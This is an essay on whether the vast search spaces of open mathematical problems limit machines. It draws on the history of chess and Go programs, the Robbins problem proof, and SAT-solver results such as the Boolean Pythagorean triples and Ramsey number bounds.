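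### The theorems apply to people too

Dean and Naibo think open questions are hard for people and machines alike. The *parity objection* is that people settle open questions despite the complexity of provability, so it is unclear why that complexity should stop machines. A logician who commented on their post came close to this objection, arguing that people looking for an idea are also doing a kind of brute-force search, and that AI may eventually do it as well as they do.

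In 2022, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote a 54-page essay, *How can it be feasible to find proofs?*, about how mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs. In the post that introduced the essay, *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*, he accepts that no algorithm decides provability and that, if P ≠ NP, there is no practical algorithm for deciding even whether a statement has a proof of a given length. His broad answer is that mathematicians consider only a tiny fraction of possible statements, and that the proofs they find have much more structure than a formal proof needs. Mathematicians also seem to backtrack remarkably little. Gowers wanted to find out what makes these proofs findable and to write programs that find them in the same way, without large searches.

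Azerbayev (2022), in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, described a small region within the space of all statements and their proofs, containing interesting statements paired with proofs that help people understand them. Azerbayev thought it would be very fruitful to study what sets this region apart, but doubted that anyone could write down rules for finding proofs in it. The method people use is probably too complicated for that, as it seems to be for Go, so a machine would have to learn it. Whether the method is written down or learned, the useful structure is in the statements and proofs themselves, where a machine could in principle detect it too. Gowers (2017), in *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, had already analysed how people reduce the search space, with the goal of "educating computers rather than humans".

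One could reject the parity between people and computers by arguing that human minds can do things no computer can. The philosopher John Lucas defended a view of this kind in 1961, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. But the Fischer–Rabin bound on proof length would still apply, since even a very insightful person couldn't write out 10³⁰⁸ symbols. People have also proved only finitely many theorems and failed to settle many questions, and that record doesn't require an ability to decide every statement.

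Another reply is that people don't search for formal proofs. Gowers compares the arguments in research papers to blueprints, detailed enough to convince experts that a formal proof exists. A short blueprint may correspond to a very long formal proof. Dean and Naibo answer that finding the informal argument is usually the harder part, and that turning it into a formal proof is mostly routine. Machines can also write informal arguments. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* quotes Gowers as saying in August 2026 that language models "can find proofs of difficult statements as well".

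The fact that the theorems apply equally to people and machines doesn't show that any particular machine is as good as a mathematician. People might still have much better methods for the problems they care about. Whether they do depends on the particular methods, so theorems that apply to every method can't settle it.

### Why the No Free Lunch theorems don't help

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), by David Wolpert and William Macready, compares search methods that test candidates one at a time, never repeat a test, and learn only the score of each candidate they have tested. It proves that all such methods perform equally well, and no better than blind guessing, when their performance is averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates.

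An example with four closed boxes shows why. Each box either contains a coin or is empty, so there are 16 possible arrangements, and the average gives them equal weight. After any one box is opened, whatever it contains, eight arrangements remain possible, and exactly four of them have a coin in any other given box. The chance of finding a coin next is therefore one half whichever box is chosen, and the same is true after every later step. Earlier results give no information about the unopened boxes, so no strategy can use them.

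If open problems were like this, neither a machine nor a person would have a good way to choose among candidates, because the theorem applies to both. Mathematicians who do better than blind guessing must therefore be working on problems that differ from this average.

Combinatorial problems are very untypical of the problems the theorem averages over. The edges among five points can be coloured with two colours in 1,024 ways, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label each colouring good or bad. The rule "no triangle has all its edges the same colour" picks out one of these labellings in 45 characters. Fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰ labellings, or less than one in 10¹⁵⁷, can be described in fewer than 500 binary digits (about 62 characters). Almost all the labellings in the theorem's average can be stated only by listing them case by case.

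The theorem also assumes that a method learns about candidates only by testing them. For an open problem in combinatorics, a person or a machine also has the definition, which makes pruning possible. Similar candidates also have related scores. In the search for a good colouring on 43 points, changing the colour of one edge affects only about 1% of the groups of five, so the score of one colouring helps predict the scores of its neighbours. On average over all possible scorings, it would give no information about them.

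## Past predictions about machine search and how they turned out

Theorems that cover every method or every problem can't settle how well machines will do on the problems people choose to study. People have made predictions about this since the 1950s, and many of the deadlines have passed. Most of the predictions concern board games, which, like open problems in combinatorics, have simple rules and an enormous number of possibilities.

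### Chess

In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a program that proved statements of elementary logic by imitating how people approach them. According to Dean and Naibo, it was the only working system at the conference where the term "artificial intelligence" originated. Two years later Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and one would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".

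Both predictions failed. No computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997. *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, Beeson's 2003 survey, dates the predicted theorem to 1996, when a computer proved the Robbins conjecture. It doesn't count the four colour theorem of 1976 because the computer only checked cases that mathematicians had prepared. The nearest thing to a success before the deadline came in 1966, when a user guiding a program called SAM towards a proof of a known theorem noticed that an equation it had derived led directly to the answer to a related open question.

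Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained in 1950 why a chess program could not calculate every possible game. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, there are about 1,000 ways to play a move and its reply, so a game of 40 such pairs has about 10¹²⁰ variations. At a billion billion variations a second, working through them would take about 3 × 10⁹⁴ years. Shannon concluded that perfect play by exhaustive calculation was impractical, but he thought a program could play well by looking a few moves ahead and then estimating which side had the better position, for example by counting pieces.

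A pruning method called *alpha-beta search* greatly reduced this work. Suppose a program has established that move A leaves it at least level, whatever the opponent does. It then looks at move B, and the first reply it examines wins one of its pieces. It can reject B without looking at any other reply, since one good reply is enough to make B worse than A. Looking eight moves ahead with 35 options each time leads to about 2.3 × 10¹² final positions. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it needs only about 3 million of them to reach the same decision as a full search to that depth.

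IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, combined this kind of pruning with special chips that examined up to 200 million positions a second. At that speed, a machine running since the Big Bang would have examined fewer than 10²⁶ of the more than 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions.

Of the chess sceptics, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came closest to the search-space objection. He argued in 1965 that people "zero in" on the promising part of the board, while programs have to count out alternatives. He was describing the programs of the time and set no deadline, but Deep Blue later won largely by counting out alternatives. Douglas Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Asked in 1988 whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000, Kasparov said "No way". Deep Thought, a forerunner of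 Deep Blue, beat one ten months later.

David Levy, a strong Scottish chess player, made a more accurate prediction. In 1968 he bet several AI researchers, including McCarthy, that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 and didn't lose a match to a computer until 1989.

### Go

Two months after Kasparov's defeat, the New York Times ran an article about Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A position on the full 19-by-19 board offers about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives some 10³⁶⁰ possible games. In the article, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made what is now probably the best-known failed prediction about Go: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or "maybe even longer". Retellings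 often credit the prediction to the newspaper itself, as does the magazine passage that Wei reproduces in *Notch one more for computers*.

In the same article David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force searching "completely and utterly worthless for Go". He was right, because Go has a very large number of possible moves and its positions were also hard to judge. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning at chess, but nobody had a comparably simple method for Go, so looking ahead a few moves didn't help much. I. J. Good, a British statistician, had pointed out in 1965 that a Go programmer would have to state the principles of good strategy or write a program that could learn them. He expected Go to be harder than chess for this reason.

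The first real advance came in 2006, when Rémi Coulom's Go program Crazy Stone began to evaluate a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. These games are called *play-outs*. Crazy Stone beat the professional Yoshio Ishida in 2013, though with a head start of four stones. A 2014 Wired article, excerpted in Hot Air's *The mystery of Go, the ancient game that computers still can't win* (2014), still called expert-level Go "one of AI's greatest unsolved riddles". Coulom guessed at the time that solving it might take another ten years. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

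AlphaGo used two neural networks. The *policy network* assigned each legal move a probability of being the one a strong player would choose. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from human games, and it picked the move actually played 57% of the time. The *value network* estimated the chance of winning from a position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself, with the eventual winner as the label. A tree search combined the two:

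1. Start from the current position and follow moves that the search has already explored. At each step, take the move with the highest total of its average result so far and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the policy network's probability for the move and shrinks each time the search tries it.
2. On reaching a new position, use the policy network to assign probabilities to the next moves.
3. Estimate the chance of winning there. The 2016 version averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick play-out.
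4. Update the average result of every move on the path, and start again.
5. When time runs out, play the move that the search has tried most often.

If the search concentrates on five moves in each position instead of 250, looking ten moves ahead involves about 10 million sequences instead of 10²⁴. With the value network, the program does not have to search to the end of the game. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used neither play-outs nor human games.

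The policy network was the kind of mechanical sieve that Poincaré had thought impossible, and the search could also override it. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that the network had given a human player about a one in 10,000 chance of choosing. Commentators first took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. A program that learns its preferences from experts can therefore still make choices that experts wouldn't, at least when it has an independent way to test them.

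Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, made the prediction that came closest on timing, though he was wrong about the method. He wrote in 2007 that a machine could play Go at world-champion level within ten years, using essentially the brute-force approach that had worked for chess.

### Winning a game and solving it

A program can beat the best human players and still be far from perfect. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. *Solving* a game means proving what the result will be if neither side makes a mistake.

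In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. This was thirteen years after their program Chinook won the world title against human players. They worked from both ends of the game. First they computed the correct result for every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. Then they searched forward from the start until the lines of play reached positions with known results. To prove that a player can at least draw, it's enough to find one adequate move for each of that player's turns, but the proof has to cover all of the opponent's replies. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions and the work took about 10¹⁴ calculations, or one for every five million positions, so even a full proof required examining only a minute share of the search space.

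Nobody has solved chess or full-size Go. Complete tables of results for chess cover only positions with up to seven pieces, and a game starts with 32. Shannon's claim that perfect play was out of reach has held for more than 75 years. The gap between playing well and playing perfectly is the same as the gap in combinatorics between finding one good colouring and proving that none exists. Computer victories at chess and Go are evidence about finding good candidates, but checkers is a better comparison for proofs of impossibility because it has been solved.

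### The Robbins problem

The Robbins problem comes from algebra, but the search for a proof ran into the same explosion of possibilities. A *Boolean algebra* is a system that obeys the laws of "and", "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y", and n(x) for "not x". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that all the laws follow from three equations. Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is

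n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

His student Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could replace the third one:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Ordinary logic satisfies this equation, because the left side amounts to "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which is true exactly when x is. A system that satisfies Robbins's three equations is called a Robbins algebra, and the open question was whether every Robbins algebra must also obey all the other laws of ordinary logic. The logician Alfred Tarski gave the problem to many of his students, and none of them solved it.

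Listing small examples could not settle the problem, because any Robbins algebra that wasn't Boolean would have to be infinite, as Winker (1990) explains in *Robbins algebra*. Steve Winker had taken up the problem in 1979 and brought it to Larry Wos at Argonne National Laboratory. Wos suggested looking for extra conditions that would force a Robbins algebra to be Boolean. According to Obermiller (1997), Wos admitted that Winker would learn nothing mathematically from this, but thought a gambler would find it very informative.

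Finding conditions sufficient to make a Robbins algebra Boolean turned out to be the decisive step. Winker proved by hand that it's enough for the algebra to contain elements c and d with c + d = c, or even just n(c + d) = n(c). A Boolean algebra trivially contains such a pair, since "false" can serve as d. The remaining task was to derive the existence of one such pair from Robbins's equations. Dean and Naibo stress that a person found this reduction and that it was far from obvious it would be sufficient.

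William McCune, also at Argonne, gave the remaining task to his program EQP, which produces new equations by substituting old ones into each other. For example, given n(n(x)) = x and x + n(x) = 1, such a program can replace x with n(x) in the second equation and use the first to simplify the result to n(x) + x = 1. Every new equation can then combine with all the others, so the number of equations tends to grow out of control. EQP treated sums that differ only in order or grouping as identical. This avoided many duplicates, but it also allowed two expressions to match in an enormous number of ways, so McCune had EQP use only the simplest matches. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Robbins equation*, a pair of equations then sometimes produced tens of inferences instead of millions. However, the restriction could have blocked every route to a proof.

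McCune ran fourteen searches of several days each, using about five weeks of processor time. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, quotes him as saying it was "not a simple matter of giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He watched the output and adjusted the settings between runs. The successful run began on 2 October 1996 and lasted eight days. Dean and Naibo report that it produced 49,548 equations from about 2.6 million attempts at rewriting. The settings limited equations to 70 symbols. Even with a single variable, there are about 10³⁰ expressions of that length, many of them rearrangements of each other.

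The proof itself was short. EQP's first version established n(c + d) = n(c). A simplified version takes 13 lines to show that c + d = c, with

c = x + x and d = n(n(x + x + x) + x).

In a Boolean algebra, x + x + x equals x, so d simplifies to "not (not x or x)", which is always false. EQP found this complicated expression for "false" without being able to assume the usual laws of Boolean algebra.

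In 1991 the New York Times published Gina Kolata's *Computers Still Can't Do Beautiful Mathematics* (Kolata, 1991). In December 1996 Kolata wrote on its front page that the Robbins proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". Wos saw the proof as a sign of "reasoning power" and considered it a far bigger achievement than beating chess masters. Kolata's article also described the conjectures that computers had proved earlier as easy, which Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* disputed. Burkhead (1996) was less impressed by the proof, pointing out in *breakthrough in AI* on the day the story appeared that people had supplied the conjecture and written all the software.

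Dean and Naibo call the search brute force, and Liu also thinks the computer contributed only speed. According to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, mathematicians who studied the proof gained little insight into the problem. But Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, found that people can follow and understand the proof after a change of notation.

Whether this counts as creative depends mostly on whether "creative" describes the result or how it was reached. Either way, it is evidence against the search-space objection, since a program with fairly crude rules for discarding equations found a proof in a space it could never have searched completely. Aaronson's *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* describes the substitutions as so strange that no human had found them in 60 years. A mathematician guided by Poincaré's sense of beauty would probably have discarded them. EQP didn't select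 for beauty, which may have been an advantage here, but it needed Winker's reduction and McCune's adjustments to its settings.

### The record

Predictions about mathematics itself tend to be vaguer than predictions about games. Art Quaife wrote in 1992 that the Riemann hypothesis would one day be "fair game for automated reasoning programs", without giving a date. A mathematician working with a language model resolved the hypothesis in November 2026, but language models are very different from the provers Quaife had in mind. John Horgan's 1993 Scientific American article *The Death of Proof* suggested that computer experiments and machine-generated proofs were displacing traditional proofs. Aaronson found no such change 26 years later. Beeson judged in 2003 that theorem provers were at about the level of a first-year undergraduate and would need at least a generation of work to match a beginning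 doctoral student.

| Year | Who | Prediction | Was the size of the search space the reason? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Shannon | Perfect chess by exhaustive calculation is impractical, but skilful play is possible | Yes, for perfect play | Both parts held |
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | No | Failed; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
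| 1958 | Simon and Newell | A computer will prove an important new theorem within ten years | No | Failed; 1996 by Beeson's count |
| 1965 | Good | Go will be harder to program than chess | No, the principles of good play are harder to state | Held |
| 1968 | Levy | No program will beat him at chess within ten years | No | Held |
| 1979 | Hofstadter | No program that only plays chess will beat everyone | No, chess at that level needs general intelligence | Failed in 1997 |
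| 1988 | Kasparov | No computer will beat a grandmaster before 2000 | No | Failed the same year |
| 1992 | Quaife | Reasoning programs will one day be able to tackle the Riemann hypothesis | No | Proved in 2026, with a different kind of system |
| 1993 | Horgan | Traditional proof is dying out | No | Failed |
| 1997 | Hut | Go may take a hundred years or more | In part; the article also stressed human judgement | Failed in 2016 |
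| 2003 | Beeson | Provers need at least a generation to reach a beginning doctoral student's level | No | Roughly right |
| 2007 | Hsu | Brute force will reach champion level at Go within ten years | No, he thought the space was manageable | Right date, wrong method |
| 2014 | Coulom | Expert-level Go may take another ten years | No | Took less than two |

This table can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has a list of all the predictions people made. People remember the predictions that failed spectacularly, which is why so many accounts of computer Go repeat Hut's remark. Few mention John Tromp, a computer scientist and amateur Go player who bet in 1997 that no program would beat him in a match before 2011. He won the bet, then lost to a program about a year later.

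The table also can't show that "too large to search" is a worse reason for scepticism than others. Only two of its predictions relied on that reason at all, and one of them held. Hofstadter and Kasparov had other reasons and were wrong too. Lighthill's pessimism about general-purpose provers, which rested on the combinatorial explosion, held up well for decades. Optimists have a poor record too, since chess took almost four times as long as Simon and Newell had predicted.

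The objection's second premise is that a machine must always examine a substantial share of the candidates, so one clear exception refutes it. Chess, checkers, Go and the Robbins problem are all exceptions. This holds regardless of how many other predictions failed or how anyone chose these cases. These exceptions do not show that every large space has structure that a program can exploit, and a space of random keys has none.

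Several of these predictions were right about a particular method. Fotland was right that brute force would not work for Go. Beeson's 2003 survey gives an example from geometry, the question of how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size in four-dimensional space. The answer was then known to be either 24 or 25, but nobody knew which. A general procedure for such questions would have had to handle 100 variables. Beeson estimated that, even if the running time only doubled with each extra variable, it would take about 2⁹³ seconds, or 3 × 10²⁰ years. That same year the mathematician Oleg Musin announced a proof that the answer is 24, using inequalities that constrain every possible arrangement at once. Even if Beeson's estimate for the general procedure was correct, it did not measure how hard the problem was for another method.

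Timing is hard to predict, even for people who know the current methods well. Coulom invented the approach behind the best Go programs of the day, yet his estimate was at least five times too long. Progress can also look sudden from outside. A contest organiser told Science News (1997) that ten years earlier no computer had been close to championship level in any of the games played there. By 1997, computers had the edge in several.

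### From games to research

Games are a favourable case for machines. Epstein noted in 1999 that unambiguous rules make playing to win a well-defined problem. AlphaGo could also play itself millions of times and learn from who won each game. A program working on an open problem may fail at every attempt and learn little about which attempts were close.

Liu lists further differences. Research has no fixed set of moves and no guarantee that a solution exists. A technique that solved one problem often fails on the next, and it's hard to tell whether a partial result is progress. A single wrong lemma invalidates every proof that relies on it, whereas a Go player can make several small mistakes and still win.

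A proof in Lean can also be seen as a game with fixed rules, in which a program checks every move. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, was part of a system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But Olympiad problems are guaranteed to have solutions that a good student can find in a few hours. A research proof may also require a new definition or a lemma from an apparently unrelated field, as when an OpenAI model used algebraic number theory in May 2026 to disprove a conjecture about distances between points in the plane. Lean's rules allow all of this, but they also allow infinitely many possible next steps, compared with at most 361 from a position in Go.

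Combinatorics problems most resemble games when the goal is to find a witness, such as a good colouring. The choices are then fixed and finite, and a program can check the result quickly and often score failed attempts. AlphaGo's victory in 2016 was weak evidence that AI could prove statements about infinitely many cases, and results from mathematics are a much better guide to that.

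## Computer proofs that cover every case

Schaeffer's team needed only one calculation for every five million positions to prove that checkers is a draw. Mathematicians have also proved that various combinatorial objects don't exist, often using SAT solvers, with far fewer calculations than there were cases to rule out.

### How a SAT solver covers cases it never looks at

However the numbers from 1 to 5 are coloured red or blue, some sum a + b = c among them has all its numbers in one colour (a and b may be equal). There are 32 colourings, and *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) rules them all out with a single chain of deductions. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. But 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. If 1 is blue, the same argument works with the colours swapped.

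The chain is an example of *unit propagation*, which means that when every term but one in a condition is false, the last term must be true. Skipping the colourings in which 1 is blue is an example of *symmetry breaking*. It only halves the work here, but five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways, and a solver without symmetry breaking would repeat its work for each one.

In larger problems, propagation soon runs out and the solver has to guess a value. If the guesses lead to a contradiction, a simple program goes back and changes the last one. Modern solvers also work out which guesses were to blame and add a new condition that forbids that combination, a technique called *conflict-driven clause learning*. In the Pythagorean problem, for example, two of the triples are

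5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825².

Suppose the solver has put 5,180 and 5,865 in the first class, and 625 and 7,800 in the second. The first triple forces 7,825 into the second class and the second triple forces it into the first. The solver may have made hundreds of other guesses by then, but these four values are enough for a contradiction, so it can add the condition

(not x₅₁₈₀ or not x₅₈₆₅ or x₆₂₅ or x₇₈₀₀).

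One in 16 colourings of the numbers up to 7,825 violates this condition. The solver has examined none of these 2⁷⁸²¹ colourings in full.

For very hard problems, Heule and others use *cube and conquer*. One program splits the problem into many smaller ones by fixing the values of some variables. It tries both values of a variable, measures how much each simplifies the formula, and splits on a variable for which both values simplify it a lot. It keeps splitting until each remaining problem is likely to have a short refutation. Another program, which learns from conflicts, then finds those refutations. The smaller problems are independent, so thousands of processors can work on them at once.

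### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for a solution to the Pythagorean problem. Even splitting the first n numbers into two classes with no Pythagorean triple inside either was hard. According to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019), reaching n = 1,344 in 2008 took a custom program and hundreds of hours of computing. The record was 7,664 when Heule and colleagues began.

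Their formula for the numbers up to 7,825 has two conditions for each of 9,472 triples. Only 6,494 of the numbers belong to any triple, and many of the triples can be deleted without changing the answer. For example, 3 belongs only to the triple 3, 4, 5. Whichever classes 4 and 5 are in, 3 can be put in a class that satisfies both of the triple's conditions, so the program can delete the triple. Deleting it may leave another number with only one triple, which the program can then delete too. Repeating this until no more triples can be deleted leaves 3,745 numbers and 7,336 triples. Heule and colleagues also put 2,520, the number in the most triples, in the first class, since the two classes are interchangeable.

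About 10¹¹²⁷ colourings remained. The splitting program took roughly 1,000 seconds to divide them into exactly a million subproblems, each with between 12 and 49 values fixed, and later split these again into billions. Even if there were ten billion subproblems, each would have covered about 10¹¹¹⁷ colourings on average. The whole computation took about 35,000 processor-hours, which would be four years on a single core but took about two days on a cluster with 800 cores.

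The solver used no number theory beyond the list of triples, which is partly why Dean and Naibo call the proof refined brute force. But the proof also depended on human judgement. Heule and colleagues estimated the job would take about 300,000 hours with the standard rule for choosing where to split. Adjusting the constants in that rule by hand made the job almost ten times faster.

The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can still be split successfully. Only one of the million subproblems then has any solutions, but it has at least 2¹⁵⁶⁷, because one solution leaves 1,567 of the numbers free to go in either class. Once 2,520 is placed in the first class, every solution assigns 2,304 of the numbers identically. The solutions always put 5,180 and 5,865 in the first class, and 625 and 7,800 in the second, so 7,825 would complete a Pythagorean triple in either class.

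### Checking that nothing was missed

Anyone can check a good split of the first 7,824 numbers in about a second. No single example can prove that the first 7,825 numbers have no good split, and a faulty program that skipped a case would also report finding none. SAT solvers therefore record the conditions they add, and a separate, simpler program checks that each one is justified. To check the four-term condition above, it assumes that the condition is false, which fixes the classes of 5,180, 5,865, 625 and 7,800. Unit propagation then produces the contradiction at 7,825, so the checker doesn't have to guess or search.

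The proof for the Pythagorean problem takes up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 after compression. Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte file listing the cases, which can be used to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in another 16,000. A complete check must also show that the cases cover every possibility and that the formula expresses the right problem. The program that writes the formula is only 19 lines long, so a person can read it.

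A checker might itself have faults. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a checker with a formal proof of its correctness. This checker took 12 minutes to confirm that the million cases cover the whole search space and about 2,600 processor-days to confirm that each case is impossible.

The search for a *projective plane* of order 10 shows why certificates matter. Such a plane would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on every line and exactly one line through any two points. Clement Lam and colleagues announced in 1989 that a computer search had found none, and an independent search in 2011 also found none. Neither search produced a certificate. In 2021 Curtis Bright and colleagues redid the work with SAT solvers, produced certificates, and again found no such plane. They also uncovered inconsistencies in both earlier searches, which meant that people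 had been trusting programs that contained mistakes.

### What people did before the computer started

Several other well-known results depend on exhaustive computation, and the amount of mathematical preparation varied a great deal.

| Result | Statement | What people reduced it to | Size of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem (1976) | Four colours are enough to give neighbouring regions of any flat map different colours | Fewer than 2,000 partial maps, at least one of which any smallest counterexample would contain | Over 1,000 hours |
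| Projective plane of order 10 (1989) | No such plane exists | Planes containing a set of 19 points that meets every line in an odd number of points | About 2,000 hours on a Cray supercomputer |
| Erdős discrepancy problem, limit 2 (2014) | In any sequence of 1,161 terms, each +1 or −1, some sum of terms d, 2d, 3d and so on goes above 2 or below −2 | Almost nothing, apart from a compact way to write running totals as logical conditions | 13-gigabyte certificate |
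| Schur number five (2017) | Any colouring of 1 to 161 with five colours has a one-colour sum a + b = c | Colourings that differ in more than the names of the colours | 14 processor-years, 2-petabyte certificate |
| Keller's conjecture, dimension 7 (2019) | In any tiling of seven-dimensional space by equal cubes, two cubes share a whole face | Sets of 128 points in one finite graph, with every two joined | Formula with 39,424 variables |
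| Empty hexagon problem (2024) | Any 30 points in the plane, no three in a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with no other point inside | The direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, of each of the 4,060 triples of points | About 17,300 processor-hours |

There are infinitely many maps, tilings and arrangements of 30 points, so people had to reduce the problems about them to finite ones before a computer could start. Gauthier and Brown (2024) make this point about the four colour theorem in *A Formal Proof of R(4,5)=25*. The reduction for the hexagon problem is fairly simple. Whether six of the points form an empty hexagon depends only on whether each triple of points runs clockwise or anticlockwise, so there are at most 2⁴⁰⁶⁰ patterns to consider.

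Keller's conjecture took much more work. Oskar Perron proved it for up to six dimensions in 1940, and John Mackey found a counterexample in eight dimensions in 2002, which left only dimension seven. *On Keller's conjecture in dimension seven* (2014) showed that any counterexample there would have a certain parameter equal to 3 or 4. Andrzej Kisielewicz later reduced the question to a graph whose points are the 279,936 strings of seven digits from 0 to 5. Two strings are joined if they differ in at least two positions and differ by exactly 3 in at least one. The conjecture fails in dimension seven exactly when 128 of these strings are all joined to one another. The strings fall into 128 groups of 2,187, and such a set must have one string from each group, which gives about 10⁴²⁷ possible choices.

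That problem was finite but still too hard for SAT solvers. Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues (2019) report in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* that general-purpose symmetry breaking reduced it to a few years of processor time. They reduced the work further by proving that two of the 128 strings can be fixed in advance and that only four possibilities need to be considered for a third. One step of this proof relies on the conjecture being true in six dimensions. A solver would have had great difficulty finding that step, because the formula contains nothing about six-dimensional tilings.

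By contrast, Schur number five was a finite question from the start. A SAT solver can find a good colouring of 1 to 160 in less than a minute if it is barred from using the fifth colour for the first few numbers. Ruling out 161 took Heule 14 processor-years, and checking the proof took another 36. Standard solvers could not have done it, and early versions of Heule's method would have needed many decades. The decisive improvement was a better rule for choosing where to split the problem, which gave more weight to the conditions that every number must have a colour.

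### Exact Ramsey numbers

McKay and Radziszowski proved in 1995 that R(4,5) = 25. There are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) ways to colour the edges among 25 points, far fewer than the number of colourings in the Pythagorean problem. Even so, Gauthier and Brown knew of no proof that used SAT solvers alone. Their formal proof, like the original, begins with an argument about a single point.

Suppose the edges among 25 points are coloured red or blue so that no four points are joined entirely in red and no five entirely in blue. Choose a point with d red edges.

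1. The d points at the other ends of these edges contain no red triangle, since it would form a red group of four with the chosen point. They also contain no blue group of five. R(3,5) = 14, so d is at most 13.
2. The remaining 24 − d points contain no red group of four and, by the same reasoning, no blue group of four. R(4,4) = 18, so there are at most 17 of them and d is at least 7.
3. If every point had an odd number of red edges, the total over 25 points would be odd. But the total counts each red edge twice, so it is even. Some point must therefore have 8, 10 or 12 red edges.

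Computers can list all the possible colourings on each side of such a point. When d is 10, there are 313 on one side and 130,816 on the other. The three cases give about 58 million pairs. In a step called *gluing*, a SAT solver has to show for each pair that there is no way to colour the 128 to 144 edges between the two sides. Gauthier and Brown estimated that handling the pairs separately would take more than 16,000 processor-days. They grouped colourings that differ in only a few edges and left those edges undecided, which brought the time below 950 processor-days.

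The same approach has narrowed the range for R(5,5) without settling it. *A Computer-Assisted Proof that R(5,10;5,8)=21 for the Generalized Threshold Ramsey Number* (October 2026) still lists the bounds as 43 and 46. R(5,5) is the smallest number of points that guarantees either five joined entirely in red or five with at least k blue edges among them, when k = 10. The paper also lists the answers for easier cases, which are 17 for k = 7, 21 for k = 8 and 30 for k = 9. Angeltveit (2026) established the value for k = 9 in *An exact value for the Ramsey number R(K₅, K₅ − e)*, using a SAT solver for the few cases that his own programs couldn't finish in a reasonable time.

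A SAT formula for R(5,5) on 43 points has only 903 variables, less than a quarter of the number left in the Pythagorean problem, but each condition has ten terms instead of three. Unit propagation can place a number as soon as the other two numbers in a Pythagorean triple are in the same class. For a group of five points, it can't force an edge's colour until the other nine edges all have the same colour. The conditions the solver learns are also weaker. Combining two ten-term conditions that share one edge gives an 18-term condition, which rules out only one in 262,144 colourings of its edges.

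Gluing has a different problem, which is that there can be too many pieces to list. In a good colouring on 46 points, every point has between 21 and 24 red neighbours, and these contain no red group of four and no blue group of five. Exactly 352,366 such colourings exist on 24 points, few enough to list. For 23, 22 and 21 points, the estimates are about 10¹¹, 2 × 10¹⁵ and 5 × 10¹⁷. Angeltveit and McKay could not list these, so they used an equation that holds for every colouring and relates the numbers of edges among each point's red neighbours and among its blue neighbours. It implies that, for some points, the neighbours in one colour have unusually many edges of that colour among themselves. Only about 376,000 neighbourhoods are this extreme, and gluing enough pairs of them ruled out 46 points. The computation took about 30 processor-years, and an independent repetition with different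 programs took another 50.

A proof that no good colouring exists on 45 points would also have to allow for points with 20 red edges, and for 43 points the minimum falls to 18. Smaller neighbourhoods fix fewer edges before the gluing begins, so the gluing takes much longer. If R(5,5) is 43, as most specialists believe, a proof has to rule out every colouring on 43 points, even though at least 656 good colourings exist on 42.

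In a story Erdős told, aliens threaten to destroy the Earth within a year unless people can tell them R(5,5). Erdős thought that the best minds and fastest computers could probably find it in time, but that if the aliens asked for R(6,6), the only choice would be to attack them first. Graham and Joel Spencer published this version in 1990, and Scientific American's *Overthinking an Erdős Quote about Ramsey Numbers and Evil Aliens* reproduces it. Gasarch's *Paul Erdos On R(5) and R(6)* quotes another version from Spencer, in which Erdős says only that people should attempt to find R(5,5). R(5,5) is still unknown 36 years after Graham and Spencer published the story, although nobody has put all the world's computers to work on it.

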